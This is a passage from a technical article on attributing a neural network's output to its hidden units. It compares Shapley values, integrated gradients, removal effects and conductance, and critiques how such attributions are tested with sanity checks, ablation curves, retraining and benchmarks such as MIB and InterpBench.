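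Modelling the dependence between features leaves open which features should be players. Suppose the output needs both A and B, so neither is worth anything alone and each gets half of the credit. If we add a third feature C that always equals B, then B and C can each substitute for the other in the conditional version. A's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as in Shapley's market with one left glove and two right ones, even though the model's predictions are the same.

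*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) defends the conditional approach and offers two ways to compute it. One trains a generative model to fill in plausible values for the missing features, and the other trains a model to predict the value function directly. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on whether the scores should describe the model or the data.

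Another response is to use causal knowledge. *Asymmetric Shapley values* averages only over feature orderings that put causes before their effects, and so gives up the symmetry axiom. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orderings, lets a change in one feature alter the features it causes, and separates each feature's direct and indirect contributions.

In a network, the causal order is known exactly, but it doesn't determine how the credit is divided. In the game from the previous section in which a to e and the five neurons of the next layer are all players, restoring a to e first leaves the next layer at zero, so F stays at 0 and the later neurons get all the credit. With a conditional value function, the same order gives all the credit to a to e, because their activations determine the next layer's.

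When the players are hidden units, most coalitions produce impossible combinations of activations. For a single image, the coalitions can put the first hidden layer of the digit network into more than a million states, while all 10,000 test images put it into at most 10,000. The Shapley formula also gives every coalition size the same total weight, so on average half of the units are missing. Ablating about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random ruins its accuracy, so roughly 90% of the weight falls on coalitions in which the network has failed.

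Filling in plausible activations would avoid these states but could undo the ablation. If c and d always switch on together, a generative model given that d is on will switch c back on, and c's removal effect will fall from 3 to 0. Attribution to units is usually meant to describe the network rather than the correlations in its data, so the interventional and single-reference versions are the better default. However, their scores still depend on how the network behaves in states where training did not shape its behaviour, and no axiom guarantees that this behaviour is relevant to ordinary inputs.

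*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes this mismatch to counting sets of features that should be disallowed, and concludes that every tool based on Shapley values is fundamentally flawed.

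For example, let the output be 1 unless p is off and q is on, and suppose both are on. Because p is on, the output is 1 whatever q is, so q is irrelevant. If missing features are on half the time, v is 3/4 for the empty coalition, 1 for p alone, 1/2 for q alone and 1 for both. The Shapley value of q is therefore (−1/4 + 0)/2 = −1/8.

That score is misleading if it is read as showing which features guarantee the output. It is correct as an average effect, because q does lower the output when p is unknown. The example therefore shows that which features guarantee the output is a different question from how much each feature changes it on average, which is a weaker conclusion than the one in the 2023 papers. Disallowing some coalitions also means that the usual proof that the Shapley value is unique no longer applies, because it relies on all of them.

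### Questions that complete scores cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. It concerns questions about how the output responds to changes in one feature near its actual value, within a window of ±δ. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Complete, as defined earlier, with the target at the reference averaged if there are several reference values.
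- Linear: if the target is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole target.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods for inputs, have both properties. The theorem also requires that the feature can take values outside the window and that the reference has some probability of falling there. In addition, the class of possible models must include functions that follow the behaviour in question inside the window and continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions if the behaviour itself is piecewise linear.

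Now choose any two behaviours inside the window, such as rising and falling, and any test that uses only the scores to decide between them. Let p₀ be the test's lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and p₁ the same for the second. The theorem states that

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1.

A coin toss, which ignores the model, achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The proof is simplest for one unit u and a single reference r, where completeness makes the score F(u) − F(r). The behaviour near u determines F(u) but not F(r), so we can choose F(r) to produce any score. With more units, we choose a target that depends only on u, and the two properties then give the other units scores of 0. Models with opposite behaviour near u can therefore have identical scores, and a test that uses only the scores cannot distinguish them.

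For example, let u go from a reference of 0 to an activation of 1, and compare G(u) = |2u − 1| with H(u) = 1 − |2u − 1|. ReLUs can compute both, since |2u − 1| = relu(2u − 1) + relu(1 − 2u).

| Measure at u = 1 | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Target at u = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target at u = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value or integrated gradients | 0 | 0 |
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 2 | −2 |
| Target at u = 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

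Raising u slightly raises G and lowers H, but every complete method gives u a score of 0 in both cases. Ablation to zero also fails to distinguish the two functions. Removal effects are not complete in general, but with only one unit, ablation measures the same difference as a complete method. The gradient does distinguish G from H. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output responds to a feature, provided the change in the feature is small enough. It can fail over larger changes, as it did for unit e.

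### What the theorem does not show

The score of 0 for u correctly measures the effect of replacing u with 0, because doing so changes neither G nor H. The theorem shows that completeness does not make this score informative about slopes.

The result also does not show that completeness and linearity are incompatible, since integrated gradients satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

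The bound also concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't imply that half of all conclusions about trained networks are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average result for the functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. They state that at x = 1, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope in 25 to 50% of cases. The paper's main text omits a condition this result needs. It holds if the reference values average zero, but with n = 2 and a single reference of 0.87, the signs differ only about 1% of the time.

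Their experiments are better evidence about practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then used the scores to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images. The tasks favour local methods because they concern small changes, but on images even a 10% change was evidently too large for a slope to predict.

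These results are about inputs. The theorem extends to hidden units if we treat a layer as the input, but the richness condition then applies to the part of the network after that layer. A logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so completeness and linearity give each unit in that layer exactly its weight times its change from the reference, and we can recover the slope from the score. The theorem matters more for earlier layers, where the remaining computation can be nonlinear, as G and H are.

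### Testing the question directly, or optimising for it

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend naming the task first, then running the model on it. For G and H, one run at u = 1.1 shows whether the target rises or falls over that change.

Detecting any response within a range takes a few more runs. Suppose the target's slope never exceeds L in size, and the target departs from its original value by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ. It must then differ from that value over a stretch at least ε/L wide, so a random test point falls in that stretch with probability at least ε/(Lδ). With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this probability is at least 0.2, and runs at 11 random points reveal the change more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together. For ten features with the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate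 that about 20,000 runs are enough.

*Matryoshka attribution* instead learns an ordering of units by minimising a loss that the user chooses. It gives two reasons why the theorem does not apply. The scores are used only to order the units, so they need not sum to any particular value, and the method optimises directly for a task, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

The first reason puts the method outside the theorem's scope but doesn't make it informative about local behaviour, because an ordering of the single unit u is the same for G and H. The second reason is stronger, but it supports only conclusions about the chosen task. The method searches for units that preserve the output when all the others are replaced, so a good ordering is weak evidence of what would happen if someone raised a unit's activation by 10%.

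### Rankings across retrained networks

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated). A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do. A stable ranking is the same for every model produced by retraining. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up to a total.

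The proof takes four lines and rests on the assumption that, for any two correlated features, one trained model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The proof has been checked by computer and is sound, but it adds little because the conclusion almost restates the assumption.

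Retraining a model can reverse the order in which the scores rank its features. Caraker and colleagues report this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They argue that two training runs should disagree half the time about which of two interchangeable features ranks higher, and they observed disagreement 48% of the time in one breast cancer dataset. Their formula for how unequal the scores become is much less reliable. For boosted decision trees and two equally useful features with a correlation of 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.26 between the scores, but they measured 1.99 with the simplest trees and 1.30 with trees of depth 3. They add a correction factor fitted to the data and describe the predictions as correct only to an order of magnitude.

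The theorem places no limit on attribution within a single trained network. With only one model, stability is automatic, so any ranking that orders the units by score and breaks ties in some way has all three properties. In the five-unit network, the order c, d, e, a, b is one such ranking by Shapley value.

The theorem applies trivially to hidden units across retrained networks, so it isn't useful there. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged but exchanges the scores of the two positions. No fixed ranking of positions can be faithful to both networks, even if the neurons' activations are uncorrelated. Input features don't have this problem, because an input such as "income" means the same thing in every model.

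Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties. This remedy doesn't transfer directly to internal units, because random initialisation treats all the neurons in an ordinary fully connected layer alike. Each position has the same expected score, so averaging over enough networks would produce a tie among all of them. To compare units across training runs, researchers must first match them by what they do. If matched units still change rank between runs, the theorem applies meaningfully, and researchers should not present a ranking from one network as a fact about the task.

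## How can an attribution to units be tested?

Nobody can look up a unit's true score in an ordinary trained network, so researchers check properties that correct scores should have, use the scores to predict new measurements, or build networks whose workings they know in advance. Bad scores can pass each of these tests, so it helps to know which errors each one misses.

### Cheap checks

The quickest check is to add up the scores. For a complete method, the sum should equal the target's value minus its value at the reference. Sarpong and Commey stress that completeness is a theorem about a method, not a hypothesis about a particular dataset, so if a complete method fails this check, the error is in the calculation. Removal effects have no such theorem, so their sum of 7 in the five-unit network is not a mistake. Passing the check means little, because errors in the individual scores can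 cancel.

A second check is to disconnect a unit by setting its outgoing weights to zero, after which its score should be 0. Using activation as the score fails this check, because a disconnected unit can still be active. If the target is accuracy and every run uses a new batch of images, the score will not be exactly 0, and its size shows how noisy the other scores are. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that conductance passes the check and also gives 0 to any unit whose activation stays constant as the input changes. The check only detects nonzero scores for units that have no effect, so a method can pass it and still give 0 to units the network uses, as removal effects do for a and b.

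Identical units should get identical scores. One can test this by replacing a unit with two exact copies, each with half of the original outgoing weights, so that the network's function stays the same. Sampled Shapley values will differ slightly between the copies because of sampling error, which can't be detected from the sum of the scores. But equal scores can both be wrong, like the removal effects of 0 for the two halves of e.

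A poor scoring rule can pass all three checks. One rule from the previous section divides the total equally among all units that affect the target, so each of the five units gets 1 point. The scores add up to 5, a disconnected unit gets 0, and copies get equal shares, but the scores don't reflect how much each unit affects the target.

The remaining quick checks test whether an attribution is stable across references and samples. With zero as the reference, the Shapley values of a to e are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. With the mean activations from the earlier example, they are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Units c and d stay at the top, but e no longer ranks above a and b, so any claim about e should include the reference used. Scoring two halves of the data separately and comparing the rankings tests stability across samples. Stable rankings can still be wrong. A ranking by the size of each unit's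 weights would always pass both checks, because it uses neither a reference nor any inputs.

### Randomising the weights

A score that describes what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test methods that score pixels. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and recomputed each method's saliency map after each step. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact.

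The maps from plain gradients changed when the network was randomized, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradient of the class score at the last convolutional layer, so both methods pass. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, fails because its maps stayed nearly the same however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation, also fails. Some of the failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

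The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Integrated gradients multiplies an average slope by the change in the input, so a black background pixel gets 0 whatever the weights are, and the input's shape dominates the product.

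In a related test, a network was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as it did for a network trained on the correct labels.

For hidden units, only the layers after the units should be randomised. Randomising earlier layers changes what each unit computes, so unit 12 before randomisation has nothing in common with unit 12 afterwards, and almost any score would change. Inactive ReLU units cause the same problem as black pixels. With zero as the reference, their removal effect and their gradient times activation are both 0, whatever the later weights are. If 70 of 100 units are inactive, their tied zeros alone can make two unrelated rankings look similar. The comparison should therefore use signed scores and only the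 active units.

The test checks only whether a score changes when the weights change, so passing it doesn't show that the score measures importance. A program that printed new random numbers each time would pass. Failing is also less conclusive than it first appeared, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. The paper used images with several objects, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network. These results give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

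### Removal and restoration curves

Researchers can also test a ranking by ablating or restoring units in ranked order. For a removal curve, they ablate units cumulatively from the top of the ranking and record the target after each step. If the ranking is good, the target should fall quickly. For a restoration curve, they start with every unit ablated and restore units from the top. The target should then rise quickly if the ranking is good.

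In the five-unit network, removal effects, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all consistent with ranking the units in the order c, d, e, a, b. Removing the units one by one in this order takes F from 5 to 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Restoring them in the same order takes F from 0 to 0, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The table gives the area under each curve as a share of the largest possible area.

| Order | Restoration (higher is better) | Removal (lower is better) |
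|---|---|---|
| c, d, e, a, b | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| c, e, a, b, d | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Average over all 120 orders | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The second order is the best possible for removal, because removing d has no effect once c is gone, so d can go last. But it does worse than a random order on restoration, because restoring c has no effect until d is restored too. A study that reports only one curve can therefore favor a ranking that would do badly on the other. The curves also test only the order of the units, so removal effects, integrated gradients and Shapley values get identical curves here, even though c's score is either 3 points or 1.5 depending on the method.

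The random-order control in the last row is essential because removing units in any order eventually destroys the target, and restoring them in any order eventually recovers it. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from an image classifier in order of conductance until its prediction changed, which took 3.7 of the 5,484 filters on average and never more than 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 of 100 pictures. This comparison works as a control because it shows that removing ten filters does not usually change the prediction. Averaging many random orders that match the tested units in layer and type would be a better control.

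### Predicting the effect of removing random sets

Curves use only the sets of units that one ranking produces. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) defines component attribution more broadly, as predicting the counterfactual impact of every component on a given prediction. Its method, COAR, estimates scores that predict this impact, and the paper uses them to edit models' behaviour without further training.

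The corresponding test is to ablate random sets of units and compare the measured target with the target the scores predict. The prediction is the target at the reference plus the sum of the scores of the units left intact. In the five-unit network, we can test every set instead of a sample. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and measured values of F.

| Score | One unit removed | Two units removed | All 32 coalitions |
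|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Shapley value | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 1 point for every unit | none | none | 0.77 |

Giving every unit 1 point predicts F better than gradient times activation does over all 32 coalitions. F tends to be higher when more units are intact, so the number of intact units already predicts it fairly well. Counting can't predict differences between coalitions of the same size, so a study should test one size at a time, or at least report how well counting does.

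No set of scores could exceed 0.84 in the last column. The best straight-line fit to the 32 values gives exactly the Shapley values here, because no more than two units interact. The remaining error comes from the interactions, which no sum of single-unit scores can reproduce. A low correlation in a real network may likewise mean that the units interact strongly, not that the method is bad. Comparing the scores with the best fit shows which explanation is right, if the fit is tested on sets not used to find it.

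### When the test resembles the method

In the first column of the table, removal effects correlate perfectly with the test because it measures what defines them. Gradient times activation also does better than integrated gradients in that column, although it gives e a score of 0. The order reverses when the test includes all coalitions. A test by removal therefore favours scores built on removal, and the size of the removed sets can determine which method ranks higher.

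Dhamdhere and colleagues warned that their test, which ablated filters one at a time, favours gradient times activation in this way. They kept the test because it could still distinguish conductance from activation and internal influence.

The choice of reference causes a similar bias. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing methods on language models, evaluates every circuit by replacing the activations of units outside it with those from a matched counterfactual prompt. Circuits found with the same replacement did better than circuits found with mean or optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues say this is expected, because the search then resembles the evaluation. *Matryoshka attribution* resembles it even more closely, because it trains its scores to maximise the logit difference that the benchmark measures. A good result then mainly shows that the training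 succeeded and carries over to new prompts.

One remedy is to test without ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four groups of five image classes, picked the filters with the highest scores for those classes, and trained a small classifier on only these filters. With five filters, the average accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation and 47% for activation. With twenty, conductance's lead over gradient times activation narrowed to 88% against 84%. A method can wrongly pass this test too, because a filter may distinguish two classes well without affecting the network's answer.

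### Retraining after removal

Removal can harm a network just because it puts the network in a state unlike those it encountered in training. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019 for input features, is meant to rule out this explanation. It deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image, retrains the network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the scores identified the important pixels, accuracy should stay low even after retraining. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than deleting random pixels.

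*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this result to the test itself. Pixels with large negative scores rank last, so they are not deleted. They often belong to the object and count as evidence for another class that shares the feature. If the target is a probability, a pixel can even get a negative score while raising the logit of the correct class, provided it raises other logits more. The retrained network learns to recognise the object from these pixels.

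They therefore reversed the procedure by keeping the highest-scoring pixels and deleting the rest. Under the original test, plain gradients, smoothed gradients and integrated gradients had all done worse than random when 90% of pixels were deleted. When Cai and colleagues kept the top pixels, integrated gradients was consistently the best of the three on three small datasets. A version of the test that fine-tunes only the last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, runs about 100 times faster than full retraining.

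The argument for the new test is partly circular. One reason given for it is that it ranks integrated gradients first, as expected from theory. The test also replaces deleted pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses as its reference. But it does not always favour integrated gradients, which did hardly better than random on one image transformer.

Retraining is less suitable for hidden units, because it can change other units so that they compensate for a missing one, as happened when Meyes and colleagues pruned an image classifier. Freezing the earlier layers, as in the version that needs less compute, limits this compensation but doesn't prevent it.

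### The benchmark's area score

Mueller and colleagues turned restoration curves into a standard score. Let m(C) be the difference between the logits of the correct answer and of the counterfactual prompt's answer when only the units and connections in circuit C are intact. Everything outside C takes its activations from the counterfactual prompt. The faithfulness of the circuit is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

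where N is the whole network and ∅ is the empty circuit. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it reproduces the full logit difference. A method's scores determine which components enter first as the circuit grows.

The benchmark measures f at ten sizes, expressed as fractions of the network (0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1). The area under this curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher is better. The restoration area of 0.58 in the five-unit network is a score of this kind. A related measure, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The benchmark counts size in connections, and a unit counts as all of its outgoing connections. This puts rankings of units at a disadvantage against rankings of connections, because each unit takes up more of the size limit.

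*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding components that help a model perform a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on that task, including undesirable behaviour.

*Matryoshka attribution* reports two flaws in CPR. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so faithfulness can rise far above 1 at some sizes and offset poor results at others. For example, the five neurons in the next layer of the five-unit network contribute 4, −3, 3, 2 and −1 to F. Keeping only the three positive ones gives 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, a faithfulness of 9/5 = 1.8. Restoring the neurons from the most positive to the most negative gives a CPR of 1.22, even though the circuits along the way behave quite unlike the whole network. Mueller and colleagues had already conceded that they could not bound either measure.

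Second, the sizes are spaced logarithmically but the area is measured on a linear scale, so large circuits dominate the score. Half of the area comes from the interval between 50% and 100% of the network. A random order with a faithfulness of about 0 at 50% must still reach 1 at 100%, so it scores about ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 without any information about which units matter. Faithfulness at small sizes barely affects the score. An order that is fully faithful with 0.1% of the network scores 0.999, while one that recovers nothing until it includes 10% still scores 0.925.

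CMD penalises excess faithfulness, but Edin and colleagues object that it also penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components. A neuron that contributes −3 has a large effect, so a ranking by absolute score includes it early. In the example, adding it right after the neuron that contributes 4 lowers faithfulness from 0.8 to 0.2 and worsens the CMD.

*Matryoshka attribution* proposes a replacement called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the correct answer the higher logit, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. It always lies between 0 and 1. A random order that succeeds on almost no prompts until the circuit is complete scores only about 0.05, because the last doubling in size is now a tenth of the scale. However, compactness ignores partial effects, such as a circuit that recovers half of the logit difference but not enough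 to change the answer.

### Networks with a planted answer

All the tests described so far compare scores with other measurements on the same network. If researchers decide in advance how a network works, they can compare the scores with how they designed it to work.

Designing the training data does not guarantee which features a network will use. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images where objects in the centre and at the edge both indicated the label. It reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the centre. They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and finds the most common colour among the objects in an image by detecting each colour and counting its pixels. A colour detector fires only if the red, green and blue values all match, as in relu(R + G + B − 2), where each letter is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The correct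 attributions are known for the input pixels, so the test covers hidden units only by analogy.

Zhang and colleagues required a method to score at least 0.5 on F₁ to pass. F₁ combines the share of credit that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels found. Integrated gradients and occlusion, which is ablation applied to the input, both passed when the reference was the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when it was black. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign of their contribution wrong, so it passed only when the scoring ignored signs.

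They also used this network to evaluate three popular tests that change pixels and measure the output. They ranked the methods by agreement with the truth and by each test, then calculated how well each test's ranking correlated with the true one.

| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts unpredictably to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (a restoration curve) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (a removal curve) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
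| Sensitivity-N (removing sets of pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Even when the network responded predictably, insertion and deletion were only moderately reliable for identifying the best method. When it responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may, insertion became useless. The test that compared scores with the effects of removing sets of pixels remained the most reliable. This supports testing on many sets of pixels instead of along one curve.

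Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the circuit is known exactly. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that such networks are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero. Tracr tasks also did little to distinguish between methods. In an earlier comparison on a few tasks, some from Tracr, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts to mask out, recovered circuits about equally well.

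InterpBench instead trains ordinary-looking transformers to contain a chosen circuit that implements a known program. During training, the experimenter swaps a component's activations between two inputs. If the component has a role in the program, the network's output must change as the program's would; otherwise it must stay the same. Gupta and colleagues added the second requirement because in networks trained without it, components outside the circuit often affected the output.

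The recovery score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit gets a higher score than one outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 16 networks, ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing and was statistically indistinguishable from attribution patching with integrated gradients. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly. The gradients in these networks were very small, perhaps because training had continued until the circuits were perfect, so the poor result for ordinary attribution patching may reflect how the networks were made.

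Mueller and colleagues used the same measure on one further network, trained to contain a circuit for the indirect object task.

| Method | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of one connection at a time | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the input | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the activations | 0.81 |

Ordinary attribution patching did well here, but exact patching, which it is supposed to approximate, did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples, and that removing one connection at a time misses the joint effects of several connections. The smaller differences in this table mean little, because the test used only one network and random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

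A planted circuit can test whether an attribution finds the circuit's parts, but not whether it gives each part the right amount of credit. Suppose we add five disconnected units to the five-unit network. Shapley values and integrated gradients then score a perfect 1 for recovery, removal effects score 0.8 because a and b tie with the disconnected units, and gradient times activation scores 0.7. A rule that gives each working unit an equal share also scores 1.

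Which components matter in a network with a planted circuit can also depend on the reference value. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their means, only components inside the circuit had an effect, but when they used zero, some components outside it did too. Training had only required that swapping the outside components' activations between inputs leave the output unchanged, so those components could still supply a constant that the network depends on.

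### An order of tests for a small network

With twenty units or fewer, no sampling is necessary, because one computer can run every coalition. The following order finds the cheapest mistakes first.

1. Run the scoring code on the five-unit network, where the exact scores are known. Add a disconnected unit and a copied unit to check that the code handles both.
2. Choose the target, the reference and the inputs for the real network, then run every coalition and store the results. With all units intact, the target must equal its ordinary value. If the units form a whole layer that no connection bypasses, setting them all to constants must give the same output for every input.
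3. Calculate the exact Shapley values and the effects of removing and restoring each unit. Large gaps between these scores identify units that interact.
4. Compare any faster score, such as gradient times activation, with the stored results for coalitions of each size, alongside the best straight-line fit for that size. Apply the weight-randomisation test to these faster scores too. Scores calculated from the stored results depend on the weights by construction.
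5. Draw the removal and restoration curves. The random control at each size is the average stored value for that size, so it has no sampling error. The best possible restoration order can also be found exactly. Starting from the empty coalition, calculate best(S) = v(S) + the largest best(S without i) over the units i in S. For twenty units this takes about 10 million steps and no further runs of the network.
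6. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a second reference and with new inputs. Claim that one unit matters more than another only if their order survives both changes.
7. Run any intervention that the stored results do not cover, such as raising an activation by 10%, before using the scores to predict its effect.

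## How do the methods compare when run on the same units?

On the five-unit network, with zero as the reference value, four of the methods give these scores.

| | Removal effect | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| d | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
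| Passes through the network | 6 forward | 1 forward, 1 backward | 4 forward, 4 backward | 32 forward |

Integrated gradients needs only four steps here because the kinks lie one quarter and one half of the way along the path, so averaging the slopes at the midpoints of the four quarters gives the exact average slope. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance where the kinks are, so more steps are necessary.

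All four methods rank c and d highest, but they differ on a, b and e, whose effects can be hidden by redundancy or saturation. Comparing the methods on only the highest-scoring units can therefore make them look more alike than they are.

The methods' compute requirements diverge quickly as the number of units grows. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has 1,057 units if we count each attention head, each MLP block and the input. For one prompt, removing each unit once takes 1,058 runs, and estimating Shapley values from 1,000 random orders takes about a million. Gradient times activation still takes one forward and one backward pass.

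### Image classifiers

In 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues ran two tests on the filters of an Inception network. In the first, they compared each method's scores with the effects of removing single filters. In the second, they trained small classifiers on the filters that each method ranked highest for a few image classes.

| Method | Correlation with removal effects | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
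|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 57% | 84% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 69% | 88% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 49% | 73% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 47% | 60% |

Gradient times activation did best on the first test, which favours it for the reason given earlier, and conductance did best on the second. Conductance splits joint effects between units, as integrated gradients does for c and d, so its scores should differ from the effects of removing units one at a time, even when the scores are correct.

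A less obvious weakness of the correlations is that Dhamdhere and colleagues calculated each one over the ten filters that the method had ranked highest for an image. A filter that behaves like e gets 0 from gradient times activation and never enters that method's top ten, so missing it cannot lower the correlation. The 0.92 shows that high scores were accurate, but not whether important filters received low scores.

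Ablation and conductance also used different reference points. Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, which forces its output to zero. Conductance measures change from a baseline input, such as a black image, on which the filter may still be active.

The second test does not rely on removing units, but it was small. Accuracy was measured on roughly 400 images, about 20 for each of five classes in each of four tasks. Conductance's 12-point lead with five filters is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 3-point lead with twenty could easily be. On the task of telling apart five types of boat, internal influence narrowly beat conductance when the classifiers used 15 filters.

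A network's redundancy may also affect such comparisons. In this Inception network, a handful of filters determined each prediction. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that a text classifier for reviews spread its predictions over many filters, and they described its behaviour as redundant. Removing one unit at a time is a worse standard in a redundant network, because it understates the importance of units like a and b.

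In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou compared Shapley values with conductance on Inception-v3 by removing many filters together. Removing the 20 filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 8%. They had to remove about twice as many filters to reduce accuracy to chance when they went in order of conductance instead of Shapley value.

This test closely resembles the Shapley calculation, which used the same replacement and the same target. The algorithm stopped going through each random order once accuracy had collapsed, so the Shapley values come almost entirely from networks with few filters removed. The test also removes few filters, only the top 20 of 17,216.

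Conductance was also at a disadvantage because it explains a class score on one image, so it has to be averaged over images to rank filters by their effect on overall accuracy. Each layer's conductances add up to the whole change in the target, so a filter in a narrow layer tends to get a larger share than an equally useful filter in a wide one, which distorts a ranking across layers. The experiment is good evidence that the Shapley ranking finds filters whose removal ruins the network, but weaker evidence that conductance is a bad measure of a filter's contribution to a class score on one image.

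### A shared benchmark for language models

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark MIB (2025) tests interventions, gradient methods and learned masks on the same four language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, addition, subtraction, multiple-choice questions, and easy and hard science questions. Not every model does every task, so there are 12 combinations of model and task. The units are attention heads, MLP blocks and the input, and a separate ranking covers the connections between them.

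*Matryoshka attribution* reports results for many methods on these units. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations on validation data. CPR is the benchmark's area under the restoration curve, and compactness is the share of correct answers averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Compute is given per task, not per prompt.

| Method | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
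| Restoring one unit at a time | 63,000–144,000 forward | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Removing one unit at a time | 63,000–144,000 forward | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times activation | 100–1,000 backward | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 backward | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 backward | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 backward | 1.29 | 0.46 |
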